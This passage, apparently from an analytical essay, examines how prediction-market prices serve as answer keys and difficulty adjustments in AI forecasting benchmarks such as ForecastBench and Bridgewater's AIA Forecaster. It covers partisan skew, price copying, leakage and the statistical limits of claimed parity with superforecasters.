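Races in the same election aren't independent, so even a century might not be enough. Gelman told Croucher that when one party's supporters are less willing to answer polls in one state, the same tends to be true in others, so polls could miss in the same direction in most of the close races. That direction can also change. In November 2025, a leading polling average understated the Democrat by about ten points in New Jersey's race for governor and by five in Virginia's.

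Under the formula for related contracts, 50 races whose edges have a correlation of 0.5 contain about as much information as two independent races. With 100 independent races like the one above, the AI that answers 55% would still trail the market about 31% of the time. If all 100 races always went to the same party, it would trail 55% of the time, the same as with one race.

A lopsided election can also make compression toward 50% look like partisan skew. Suppose the favorite in each of 40 races costs 70 cents but has a 76% chance of winning, which is one of the smaller errors that Le's estimates imply for political markets. If 30 of the favorites are Democrats and ten are Republicans, Democratic candidates are on average 3 points too cheap across the 40 races. An analyst might conclude that the market leans Republican, even though both parties' favorites are underpriced by the same amount.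 In 2026, when Democrats were the market favorites across the board, compression alone could have produced an apparent Republican lean.

Testing for skew therefore requires races from several elections, with favorites from both parties. Bell's *Live analysis of prediction market accuracy* applies two suitable methods to Polymarket and Kalshi. One compares the predicted chance of a Republican win with how often Republicans win, and the other regresses the pricing error on party and exchange. The project tracks 6,810 electoral markets, but Kalshi has listed election contracts only since October 2024, so its thousands of contracts cover very few national elections.

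Crane and Strumpf report that the economist Eric Zitzewitz studied prediction market returns from 1880 to 2025 and found no evidence that either left-leaning or right-leaning candidates were overpriced. This is the best evidence against a permanent skew, but it is compatible with temporary skews like the one Romney's backer caused, because errors that favor Republicans in one year and Democrats in another cancel out in a long average. Temporary skews are harder for benchmark designers to correct, since a formula based on past elections can't predict which party the next error will favor.

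### How a benchmark rewards a lean

An AI could have its own partisan lean, perhaps from its training data or the news it reads. The table compares four AI systems using the earlier example of a Republican whose contract costs 60 cents and whose true chance of winning is 55%.

| AI's forecast | Score against the price | Expected edge | Edge if the Republican wins | Edge if the Democrat wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
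| 65% | 0.0025 | −0.0075 | +0.0375 | −0.0625 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.0025 | +0.0025 | −0.0425 | +0.0575 |
| 50% | 0.0100 | 0 | −0.0900 | +0.1100 |

If a market overstates the Republican candidate's chance of winning by five points, and AI forecasters are scored on how closely they match the market price, an AI with the same five-point error gets a perfect score. An accurate AI ties with one that overstates the Republican's chance by ten points. An AI that understates it by five points gets the worst score of the four, although its forecast is as close to the true chance as the market's.

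Scoring against outcomes gives the accurate AI the best expected score, but that AI never ranks first in any single race, because the 65% forecast scores best if the Republican wins and the 50% forecast scores best if the Democrat wins.

In real elections two years apart, opposite partisan leans can each give an AI an edge over the market. In 2024, an AI that gave Trump a 70% chance would have had an edge of about 0.07 over Polymarket's average price in the final month. In 2026, an AI that gave Democrats an 85% chance of winning the Senate would have had an edge of 0.045 over Kalshi's price of 74 cents. Either edge could have come from better information or from a partisan lean that happened to match the winner.

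The problem also affects questions that aren't about elections. Paleka and colleagues point out that many outcomes in a given period depend on the same few events, such as which party wins. A good forecaster estimates each question's probability under a Republican win and under a Democratic win, then averages the two. A gambler can instead pick a winner and answer every question as if that party had won.

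Suppose the election is a coin flip and a benchmark has 100 questions about later policy, each with an 80% chance of a yes if the Republican wins and a 20% chance if the Democrat wins. A careful forecaster answers 50% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. A gambler bets on the Republican and answers 80% every time, for an expected score of 0.16 if the Republican wins and 0.52 if the Democrat wins, an average of 0.34. The gambler is the worse forecaster, but half the time the gambler will finish well ahead on the benchmark, and the result will look reliable because it covers 100 questions.

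If many AI systems gamble on an election and some pick each party, those that guess correctly will lead the ranking. Paleka and colleagues cite Sempere and Lawsen (2021), who showed that people in forecasting contests can improve their chances of doing well by betting confidently on key variables or by betting against the other contestants. In 2025, Paleka's team was unsure whether language models did this. To do so, a model would have to assume the same winner on every question, and models' answers to related questions were often inconsistent.

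They suggest testing forecasters on several separate periods. A gambler has a one-in-two chance of guessing the winner of one coin-flip election, but only a one-in-eight chance of guessing three in a row. Adding more questions that depend on the same election doesn't lower the gambler's chances.

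## The AIA Forecaster: open questions scored against live prices

Alur and colleagues needed only one week in August 2025 to score Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster on open questions, because they used current market prices as the answer key. Testing forecasters over several separate elections takes years.

### How the system forecasts

The AIA Forecaster runs a language model, usually OpenAI's o3, ten times on each question. In each run the model searches the news, chooses further searches based on what it finds, and gives a probability. Another model, the supervisor, looks for disagreements among the ten runs and searches for evidence that would settle them. If the supervisor reports high confidence in a new forecast, the system uses that forecast. Otherwise it uses the average of the ten probabilities.

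The last step moves the forecast away from 50%, because Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge too much. It raises the odds to the power 1.73, which turns 70% into 81%. The correction for political prices has the same form, with an exponent of 1.83 in some periods. On 498 ForecastBench questions, this step improved the system's Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Superforecasters, people selected for outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.1110, which was not statistically significantly different from the system's score.

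### A week of open markets

Each night from August 15 to 21, the researchers collected open markets from a popular exchange, kept those on subjects such as politics, economics and technology, and dropped those with little trading. They then drew 250 at random from the roughly 1,500 that remained. They report 1,750 open markets, which equals seven nights of 250, so the total probably counts some markets more than once. If the same 1,500 markets had been available every night, the draws would have covered about 1,080 different ones.

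The researchers left prices out of the prompt and blocked the largest prediction market sites. Price leaks through news articles may be rare. Levy's (2025) Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, used 1,024 AI-written summaries of news about Polymarket questions. Only eight contained the current price or a figure close to it.

Live questions also avoid the leaks that affect backtests, because their outcomes haven't been decided. In one backtest, the researchers set a search tool to exclude anything from after July 21, 2024, but it returned a share price from July 2025. They estimate that about 1.65% of search results leaked later information, with little effect on their system's score. But OpenAI's OSS-120b seemed to beat all the other models on a set of past questions until the researchers found leaks affecting 57% of the benchmark.

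They ran the system with and without search. By August 26, 64 markets had closed, and they scored those against outcomes.

| Test | With search | Without search | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 closed markets, scored against outcomes | 0.1002 | 0.3609 | 0.1111 |
| 1,750 open markets, scored against prices | 0.0522 | 0.0910 | 0 by definition |

Search helped in both tests. Without it, the system did worse on the closed markets than if it had answered 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25. Recent news matters a lot for questions that close within days, but the way markets close may also have contributed to the poor score. A market on whether something will happen by December closes in August only if the event has already happened. Suppose 100 such events each have a 20% chance, and five happen by August 26. The closed sample then contains only those five, all resolved yes, and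 the correct forecast of 20% scores 0.64 on each. Scoring forecasts against the prices of open markets avoids this problem.

### Does closeness to the price indicate skill?

Alur and colleagues reason that a forecast close to the market price is probably better because prices are informative, but this reasoning fails for a perfect forecaster. Someone who knew every outcome would answer 100% or 0%, and her squared distance from the price would equal the price's own Brier score. That score was 0.1106 on a set of past questions that the researchers chose with the same filters. Scored against prices, a perfect forecaster would therefore have done worse on those questions than the system without search did on the open ones (0.0910).

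No real forecaster knows the outcomes in advance, though. A forecaster who knew only the true probabilities would score the square of the difference between the market price and the true probability, which is usually small.

The square root of 0.0522 is 0.23, so the system's forecasts were typically about 23 percentage points from the price. Squaring gives large gaps extra weight, so a system that matched the price on four questions out of five and missed it by 51 points on the fifth would get the same score. Few documented price errors are near 23 points. The average favorite–longshot bias on Kalshi would add less than 0.0003 to a perfect forecaster's score. Even if every question were a political contract priced at 70 cents with a true chance of 82.5%, a perfect forecaster would score only 0.0156, or 30% of the system's score.

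Price bias can matter more if the forecaster errs in the opposite direction from the price. On that political contract, a forecast of 93% is 23 points from the price but only 10.5 points from the true probability. This could explain the whole result only if the system made such errors on nearly every question and all the prices were as wrong as the worst political ones. Most of the 0.0522 probably comes from the system's own errors.

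Price error is also unlikely to explain the finding that search helps. Search improved the score against prices by 0.0388. For a price error of 12.5 points to produce that improvement by itself, search would have to move the average forecast 15.5 points in the direction of the error.

### When the bias decides the order

The bias matters much more when comparing two good forecasters. For example, suppose a political contract is priced at 70 cents when the true chance is 75%. That five-point error is smaller than most estimates for political markets.

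| Forecast | Score against the price | Expected Brier score against the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | 0.0036 | 0.1876 |
| 71% | 0.0001 | 0.1891 |

The forecast of 76% is only one point from the true probability, but it gets the worse score against the price. Scoring against the price could penalize the AIA Forecaster's last step in the same way. If its ten runs agree with a market price of 70% and the system then raises the forecast to 81%, the change adds a penalty of about 0.013 against the price. If the true chance is 82.5%, the same change improves the expected Brier score by about 0.015.

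Some published comparisons are close enough for this to matter. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) asked four models, without search, about open Polymarket questions closing between September 2026 and the end of 2029, and measured the squared distance between their forecasts and the market price. GPT-5.5 scored 0.0658, Claude Opus 4.7 0.0721, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.0791 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.0795.

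If all prices are wrong by the same amount, the gap between two models' scores changes by twice that error times the difference between their average forecasts. This bias would account for all of Gemini's 0.0004 lead over Sonnet if yes were overpriced by two points and Sonnet's forecasts averaged one point lower than Gemini's. GPT-5.5's lead of 0.0063 over Opus is harder to explain this way, since it would take, for example, a five-point price error and a six-point difference in average forecasts. But GPT-5.5 answered only 1,104 of the questions and Opus answered 1,313, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

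In the same study, models' forecasts came closer to the market price when the models recalled similar past events more accurately. The study treats this as evidence that good recall goes with good forecasting. But a model with extensive training data on a subject may also share more of the traders' information and mistakes.

### Against the market on liquid questions

Alur and colleagues also used prices as a benchmark. They took 322 heavily traded markets that closed in April and May 2025 and asked for a forecast on five dates in each, making 1,610 questions. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.1258 against outcomes and the price scored 0.1106, where lower is better. By the researchers' count, the system was closer to the outcome than the price was on 77% of the questions, so its errors on the rest must have been large.

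The difference has a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The evidence is probably weaker than the p-value suggests, because the researchers resampled individual questions as if they were independent, even though all five forecasts for a market depend on the same outcome.

In the live test, the system had a better Brier score than the market (0.1002 against 0.1111), but 64 markets are far too few to show that it was the better forecaster. If its forecasts were typically 23 points from the price, as on the open markets, and chance contributed about 0.10 to each Brier score, the 95% interval for its edge runs from about −0.025 to +0.046. That interval includes the deficit of 0.015 on the liquid questions. Detecting a true edge of 0.011 would take roughly 1,100 independent markets.

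In a May 2026 review of research on AI forecasting, Metaculus judged this report the most careful of those claiming that AI had matched superforecasters. It still didn't consider the claim proven, because most of the evidence came from backtests and the live test was small.

### How a weaker forecaster can improve the price

On the liquid questions, the researchers also tested a weighted average of the system's forecast and the market price. The best weights were 0.33 for the system and 0.67 for the price. The average scored 0.106, better than either alone.

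This is possible because the market and the system make different mistakes. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, the market price is 70 cents and the system answers 45%. The system has the larger error, but the weighted average is about 62%, closer to the true chance than either. If the system had answered 75%, the average would have been about 72%, further from the true chance than the market price.

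There is an exact formula. If F is the forecaster's Brier score, M is the price's, D is the average squared gap between forecast and price, and w is the weight on the forecaster, then

Brier score of the average = wF + (1−w)M − w(1−w)D.

The last term is a gain from disagreement. Giving the forecaster some weight helps whenever F − M is less than D. The published scores imply that D was about 0.044 on the liquid questions, which corresponds to a typical gap of 21 points, while F − M was only 0.015.

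D is also the error measured in the open-market test. A system that copied the price would get a perfect score in that test, but averaging its forecasts with the price wouldn't improve accuracy. Disagreement improves the average only if the forecaster doesn't lose too much accuracy by disagreeing, and measuring that loss requires outcomes.

Alur and colleagues conclude that their system adds information to the market price. The gain of about 0.005 could also come partly from calibration. If political prices are too close to 50% and the system's forecasts are more extreme, averaging the two corrects the price even if the system has no new information.

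The result was the opposite for 76 ForecastBench questions from prediction markets and similar sites. The best weights were 0.87 for the system and 0.14 for the price, and averaging the two worsened the system's score from 0.075 to 0.079. But 0.075 matches the score of the version that had the price in its prompt, while the version without it scored 0.085. The price probably added little because the forecasts already reflected it.

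In the AIA Forecaster paper's own results, search improved the score by 0.031 without the market price and by 0.028 with it. This suggests that showing a model the price only slightly reduces the benefit of search, though the paper argues that the reduction is large.

A fixed weight is unlikely to be best for every question. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of AI forecasters that use search, proposes rules that change how forecasts are combined depending on the circumstances and sometimes leave out the model's forecast.

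### Prices as training labels

Developers can also train a model to match prices. Levy did this with small versions of the open model Qwen 2.5, using the 512 most-traded Polymarket questions and giving higher rewards to forecasts closer to the current price. The smallest model's log score against the price improved from 1.66 to 0.42 (lower is better), while the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.62. Because prices were both the training target and the test, these scores show that the small model learned to imitate the market, but not whether it predicted outcomes better.

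The argument for training on prices is that outcomes are noisy. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists this noise among the main obstacles to training forecasters.

Levy tested the effect of noise with arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One model trained on the correct answers. Another trained on answers randomly replaced with 0 or 100, where an answer of 70 had a 70% chance of becoming 100. After 512 examples, the first model solved about 75% of the problems and the second about 65%. A model rewarded only for the format of its answers solved about 67%, so training on noisy labels worked slightly worse than training without labels. In a separate attempt to train on real outcomes, the models ended up answering 50% to every question.

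These experiments support using exact probabilities as labels, but market prices contain errors. In a note added in October 2026, Levy also wrote that the outcome-based runs lacked a change to the training method that improves calibration, which weakens the case against using outcomes as labels.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the choice between outcomes and prices as a tradeoff between variance and bias. For the political contract priced at 70 cents with a true chance of 82.5%, a single outcome has an expected squared error of 0.144 as a label for the true probability, while the price has a squared error of 0.0156. Averaging over similar questions reduces the outcome error but not the price error, so with ten or more such contracts the average outcome is the better label. For 5-cent contracts that win 3.4% of the time, the average outcome becomes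 the better label at about 130 contracts. Prices are therefore most useful as labels when they are nearly right or when similar questions are scarce.

Metaculus' *analysis of automated prompt engineering for forecasting* used the same idea to choose prompts, with the site's crowd forecast in place of a market price. It scored each answer as if the crowd's probability were correct. Metaculus acknowledged that this penalizes a bot that is better than the crowd, but argued that a bot with a perfect score could replace most forecasting platforms. Such a bot would also be useful on questions that no crowd has considered.

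On 230 new questions, the best prompt for GPT-4.1 raised its score against the crowd from 15.0 to 21.5. On real outcomes in fall 2025, that prompt did worse than the original, averaging 2.76 points per question compared with 4.71 over about 350 questions. Metaculus lists several untested explanations, including out-of-date crowd forecasts. The prompt may not be bad, though. A GPT-4.1 bot labeled "optimized-prompt" finished seventh among Metaculus's own 65 bots in the spring 2026 tournament, ahead of several newer models.

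## ForecastBench: the price as difficulty measure and as part of the prompt

ForecastBench, a leading comparison of AI systems with superforecasters, lets forecasters see a market price for half of the questions before they answer. The scoring uses a later price to measure how hard each of those questions was. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters. This started a dispute about whether the models were forecasting or repeating prices.

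### Questions from databases and from crowds

The institute releases a new set of questions every two weeks, currently 500. Half are "dataset questions" (for example, whether riots in the Philippines will become more frequent), which a program generates from templates and public databases. The other half are "market questions" from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative (also known as INFER).

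Of these four, only Polymarket uses real money. Manifold uses play money, and the other two combine probabilities submitted by a crowd. ForecastBench treats all four as market prices. Polymarket supplied 915 of the 2,060 market questions in the original question bank, but Karger and colleagues aimed to draw equally from each source, so most of the prices in the benchmark don't involve real money. These prices may not have the errors that economists have measured on Kalshi and Polymarket, and they may have different ones.

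The institute records each price when it builds the question set, ten days before the forecasts are due. Karger and colleagues needed the ten days to survey people. Thirty-nine superforecasters spent nine days in July 2024 on a sample of 200 questions, while AI developers received their questions 24 hours before the deadline. The superforecasters and some of the models were given the recorded price. Systems on the "tournament" leaderboard can also search the web, where they may find the current price.

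### How the first version scored open questions

A market question can stay open for years. Until a question resolved, Karger and colleagues scored each forecast by its squared distance from the crowd's forecast on the previous day, using the market price in place of the outcome. They argued that this gives a good estimate because crowd forecasts tend to approach the outcome as the resolution date nears. Once the question resolved, they used the outcome instead. They describe the same rule for open questions in their slides for a 2025 conference.

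This rule favored models that copied the recorded price. Suppose a political contract cost 70 cents when the institute recorded the price and 74 cents on the day of scoring, and its true chance of paying out is 82.5%. A model that copied the recorded price scores 0.0016, while a model that forecast the true chance scores 0.0072, where lower is better.

The first published results combined both kinds of score. On 76 market questions, the superforecasters scored 0.074 and the general public 0.089. For any questions still open at the time, these scores measure agreement with a crowd whose earlier forecast the superforecasters had already seen.

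If a model left a market question blank, Karger and colleagues filled in the crowd's forecast as of the due date, because they didn't want anyone to gain an advantage by copying prices from the market websites. They conceded that some might find this too generous. The top models answered every question, so the rule didn't affect their scores.

ForecastBench no longer seems to count unresolved market questions in its scores. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post that recalculates those scores from ForecastBench's public code and data, reproduces the superforecasters' current market score from their 57 resolved questions alone. ForecastBench now counts a blank answer as a forecast of 50%.

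### From a forecast to a leaderboard score

By 2025 the forecasters on the leaderboard had answered different questions. The superforecasters had taken part only once, in July 2024, and shared no questions with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Raw Brier scores would have favored whoever got the easier questions, so the institute began to adjust scores for difficulty, as *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) explains.

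On the tournament leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the squared error of its price on the day forecasts are due. The scoring program subtracts this from the forecaster's squared error to get an adjusted score, which is negative when the forecaster was more accurate than the price.

The program averages the adjusted scores and adds back the price's average Brier score across all resolved market questions. It then converts the result to a "Brier Index", which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Perfect foresight gives 100, and always answering 50% gives 50. Dominus's figures for the superforecasters in August 2026 show each step.

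| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters' Brier score on 57 resolved market questions | 0.0830 |
| Due-date price's Brier score on the same questions | 0.1003 |
| Adjusted score (first minus second) | −0.0173 |
| After adding the price's average over all questions (0.0769) | 0.0596 |
| Brier Index | 75.6 |

The overall score is the average of the market and dataset scores, so the superforecasters' 57 market questions count as much as their 521 dataset questions.

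Kučinskas and colleagues wrote that the Brier Index is strictly proper, but the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the claim after a reader objected. On a single question, a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects an index of 58 if she answers honestly and 70 if she answers 100%. The correction doesn't affect the ranking, because the program averages the Brier scores before converting them.

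Adjusting for difficulty makes rankings much more accurate. Dominus reports that in the institute's simulations, rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores.

### When a wrong price looks like a hard question

The adjustment works well if prices are accurate. The expected adjusted score is the expected edge with its sign reversed,

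(f−q)² − b²,

where f is the forecast, q the true probability and b the price's error. The forecaster therefore gets credit for b², the market's own error. The scoring program can't distinguish a question that is hard to forecast from one that traders priced badly.

This credit is the same for everyone who answers the same questions, but it can change the ranking of forecasters from different rounds. Suppose every question in one round is a political contract priced at 70 cents with a true chance of 82.5%, and every price in another round equals the true chance. A perfect forecaster would expect a Brier Index of about 75.2 in the first round and 72.3 in the second. A forecaster in the first round who was off by ten points on every question would expect 73.3 and rank above the perfect forecaster from the second.

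No real round is that extreme. In August, Cassi AI's system, the best AI on market questions, led the superforecasters by one point on the index, or 0.0047 in adjusted score. Wrong prices would explain the whole lead only if about 30% of Cassi's questions had prices as wrong as the political contract's and none of the superforecasters' questions did. It is just as possible that the adjustment favors the superforecasters. They answered their questions a few months before the 2024 US election, and the adjustment would favor them if more of the prices they faced were too close to 50%.

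The price's Brier score was 0.1003 on the superforecasters' questions and 0.0769 on average across the benchmark, so by this measure their questions were harder than usual. With only 57 questions, the difference could be luck. One 90-cent favorite losing instead of winning raises the price's average score by 0.014. Subtracting the price's score from the forecaster's removes much of this luck, because an upset usually worsens both.

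Dominus tested whether the mix of easy and hard questions had distorted the comparison. He sorted forecasts by how far the price was from 50% and found that forecasters did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%. The difference between the groups nearest to and farthest from 50% was 0.035, twice the superforecasters' edge. Much of this probably reflects weak forecasters who hedge. A model that always answers 50% scores the same as the market when the price is 50%, but about 0.25 worse when the price is near zero. Among the 90 entries that beat the market or came close, the difference was only 0.013, and correcting for it moved the superforecasters' adjusted score from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

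That correction eases the concern about the mix of price levels, but two questions priced at 70 cents can have very different errors if one is about politics and the other about sports. The test also doesn't show whether prices were more accurate in July 2024 than in 2026.

### The parity claim

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, Cassi's, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like forecasting, because dataset questions reward looking up data and past frequencies.

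The institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that two equally accurate forecasters would differ by at least this much, in this direction, 41% of the time. So the data are compatible with equal skill, but also with sizable differences. Dominus's 95% interval for the superforecasters' edge over the price runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354, which corresponds to a Brier Index from about 72.6 to 79.6 on market questions.

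The institute listed most of these problems itself. It warned that the comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, that the results could shift as more questions resolve, and that many of the confidence intervals overlap. It concluded that the evidence fits parity better than AI superiority. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) later reported overall leaderboard scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems, and 62.8 for ordinary people.

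### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the announcement in *Not So Fast*, arguing that the institute compared constantly improving AI systems with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. It also complained that the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update, although teams that discuss their forecasts do better.

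The first objection is sound, and the institute accepts it. The second goes too far, because Karger and colleagues moved the superforecasters into a group stage about halfway through the nine days, where they could read each other's forecasts and discuss the questions. The groups were small, though. Good Judgment's earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, gives an average of about eight people per question, compared with at least 16 in the company's basic paid service.

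Good Judgment also doubts that the market questions test judgment about unusual events. Its examples are whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A model can use past data to approach both, much as it would for a dataset question.

The reply cites Metaculus's outdated report that its professional forecasters had beaten bots "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935), down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

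In April, Good Judgment pointed to a large human lead on ForecastBench's market questions, where superforecasters scored 80.3 and the best AI scored 75.8. It converted these figures back to Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059 and concluded that the AI's error was about 50% larger. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, though their forecasts and their adjusted score of −0.0173 hadn't changed. Dominus found that the constant the program adds back had risen by 37%, because the market price was less accurate on the larger pool of resolved questions.

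The constant also affects the ratio between forecasters' scores. With August's constant, the same two forecasters from April would have had Brier scores of about 0.060 and 0.079, and the AI's error would have been 33% larger than the other forecaster's instead of 50% larger. The difference between their adjusted scores would still have been about 0.02.

### Models that copy the price

Good Judgment's most serious objection is that the institute didn't say whether the leading systems make their own forecasts or mostly repeat market prices. The institute had raised this problem itself in 2025, when Bastani and colleagues noticed that GPT-4.5 led all the models on market questions even though several newer ones had joined the leaderboard. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt.

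GPT-4.5 gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within half a percentage point of it. This is stronger evidence of copying than the high correlation, which isn't proof. If prices have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, forecasts can differ from them by about 3 points even with a correlation of 0.994, and a good independent forecaster will agree with the market on many questions.

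Bastani and colleagues concluded that copying the market price works because markets are accurate, but reveals little about a model's ability. They pointed instead to the baseline leaderboard, where models don't see prices and can't use tools. There, the best models' Brier scores on market questions were improving by 0.036 a year, compared with 0.015 on the tournament leaderboard. A model that copies an accurate price has little room to improve. The institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the baseline leaderboard.

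Dominus looked for copying among the top 30 tournament entries. An anonymous entry called red-lizard had the highest match rate, with 67% of its forecasts within half a point of a market price. But about half of the market questions have prices within five points of 0 or 100%. A system that answers 1% because an event is nearly impossible will often match the price without having seen it. Outside developers don't publish their prompts, so we can't tell from the data how their systems arrived at a matching forecast.

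The superforecasters used the price too. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

### The Financial Times test

In July 2026 the Financial Times compared how well an AI system, the market and superforecasters predicted the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, in a backtest starting in November 2024. According to Good Judgment's summary and Harford's column, the AI did about as well as the market.

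A system that copies the market should tie with it. Before the April 2026 meeting, the AI wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it listed Polymarket and CME FedWatch, a tool that derives probabilities from futures prices, among its starting points. The newspaper concluded that the system couldn't yet identify when the market was wrong.

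Good Judgment contrasts this with the superforecasters, who gave a rate cut in September 2025 a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at first below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but if the market was at 92%, the superforecasters' certainty gained them an edge of only 0.0064. If the Fed had not cut, their edge would have been −0.1536, enough to cancel 24 such successes. The Fed holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so the whole test covered about 14 decisions at most, too few to show that certainty was justified.

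The superforecasters' record over a longer period is better evidence. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* quotes an earlier Financial Times analysis, which found that the superforecasters were 30% more accurate on average than futures markets in 2024 and 2025. Good Judgment sells these forecasts and chose which articles to quote, but the Financial Times did the analysis.

The superforecasters in ForecastBench started from a market price and did better than it. Good Judgment's further claim, that an AI anchored to market trackers can't resist an overreaction in the market, therefore doesn't follow.

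### What a pure copier would score

Dominus calculated how a forecaster would score by copying the market price. Submitting the due-date price on every market question would give an adjusted score of zero and a Brier Index of 72.26. But the price in the prompt is ten days older and less accurate. On the 3,175 resolved questions for which Dominus had both prices, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the due-date price 0.0767. Copying the older price therefore gives an adjusted score of +0.0076 and an index of 70.93.

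If the due-date price is well calibrated and already reflects everything in the older price, the difference between their Brier scores equals the average squared change in price. Under those assumptions, prices typically moved by about 9 points in the ten days. A system with web access could gain 1.33 index points just by looking up the current price, which Bastani and colleagues had recommended over copying the old one. Most of the superforecasters' nine days fell before the due date, so any forecasts they didn't revisit may have missed some of the later news.

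Dominus also used runs in which the institute had tested its own models on the same questions with and without the price. These runs gave 30 comparisons, covering 2,916 matched pairs of forecasts. Adding the price improved the index in 29 of them, by a median of 15.66 points. The adjusted scores for the institute's models in the table are approximate because they are converted from the published indexes.

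| Forecaster | Adjusted score | Brier Index, market questions |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi, May 2026 entry | −0.0220 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Copier of the due-date price | 0 | 72.3 |
| Copier of the price in the prompt | +0.0076 | 70.9 |
| Institute's models, with the price | about +0.025 | 68.1 |
| Institute's models, without the price | about +0.158 | 51.5 |
| Always 50% | +0.173 | 50 |

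The institute's models did barely better than answering 50% every time when they weren't given the price. They did far better when they were given it, but their adjustments made their Brier score about 0.017 worse than if they had submitted the price unchanged. In the original study, Karger and colleagues had also found that including the price helped, though by less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on market questions improved from 0.133 to 0.107 when they showed it the price.

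Since market questions make up half of the overall score, a gain of 16 points on them adds about 8 points overall, which is more than the gap of about 6 between superforecasters and ordinary people. A reader who doesn't know which systems were given the market price could easily mistake its effect for skill. Epoch AI, a research organization that republishes the leaderboard, describes a score of 50% as an uninformed guess but doesn't mention that a system can score 70.9 on market questions by copying the price.

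### How many forecasters beat the price

Dominus then tested the 527 forecasters that had at least 50 resolved market questions. For each one, he resampled the questions 2,000 times to see how much the average adjusted score varied. Running so many tests will produce some false findings, so he applied a correction designed to keep them to about 5% of the significant results. After the correction, 442 forecasters were significantly worse than the price and none were significantly better.

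Dominus describes this as losing to the price the forecasters were shown, but the adjusted score compares them with the due-date price, which wasn't in anyone's prompt. A forecaster that copied the older price exactly would lose by 0.0076 on average and, with enough questions, would be counted among the 442. So 442 overstates how many forecasters did worse than the price in their prompt. A fairer count comes from the published leaderboard, where 204 of 273 entries had a Brier Index of 70.93 or less. That is still 75%, though this count doesn't test whether each shortfall could be due to chance.

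The same mismatch understates how well the superforecasters and Cassi did. If the older price was also 0.0076 worse on their questions, they beat it by about 0.025 and 0.030, respectively.

Without the correction, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) both beat the due-date price. Dominus considers the uncorrected tests fair because other people had singled out these two before his analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's main human comparison from the beginning, but less so for Cassi, which the institute singled out in July because it ranked high on market questions. Dominus tested Cassi in August on largely the same results. A new test would need to use only questions that resolved after the July announcement.

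Dominus also resampled questions as if they were independent. The superforecasters' interval excludes zero, but would include it if the standard error were about 10% larger. The formula for related contracts gives an increase of that size if their questions came in pairs whose edges had a correlation of 0.21. Questions about the same election could easily be that closely related. Cassi's standard error would have to be about a third larger for its interval to include zero.

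If these edges are real, they could reflect better information or better calibration than the market. Known pricing errors probably can't explain all of Cassi's 0.0220 edge. Even with Le's steep slope of 1.83 for political markets on Kalshi, correcting the price would gain at most about 0.017 on a question, and much less on the half of ForecastBench's market questions priced near 0 or 100%. But Cassi's true edge could be as low as 0.0055, and calibration might account for that. An earlier Cassi entry was named "ensemble_2_crowdadj", which suggests that the company adjusted its forecasts using the crowd's.

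The institute had already disclosed the advantage of seeing the price and published the scoring code, and Dominus doesn't accuse it of hiding any of this. He recommends that it also show the copier's score on the leaderboard, so readers can see at once which systems improve on the price.

### The new superforecaster round

The institute promised a new round of superforecaster predictions for fall 2026. Harford wrote in October that it was still gathering human forecasts, and it had published no results by early December. On November 19, after talking to people at the institute, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. For ForecastBench, he cited the July announcement, which claimed only probable parity.

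If superforecasters and AI systems answer the same market questions in the new round, errors in the due-date price will cancel out of the comparison between them. To find out how well either group forecasts without the price, the institute would still have to withhold it from some superforecasters, as it already does with its own models, and keep both groups from looking it up.

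## Betting benchmarks: profit and beating the price as measures of skill

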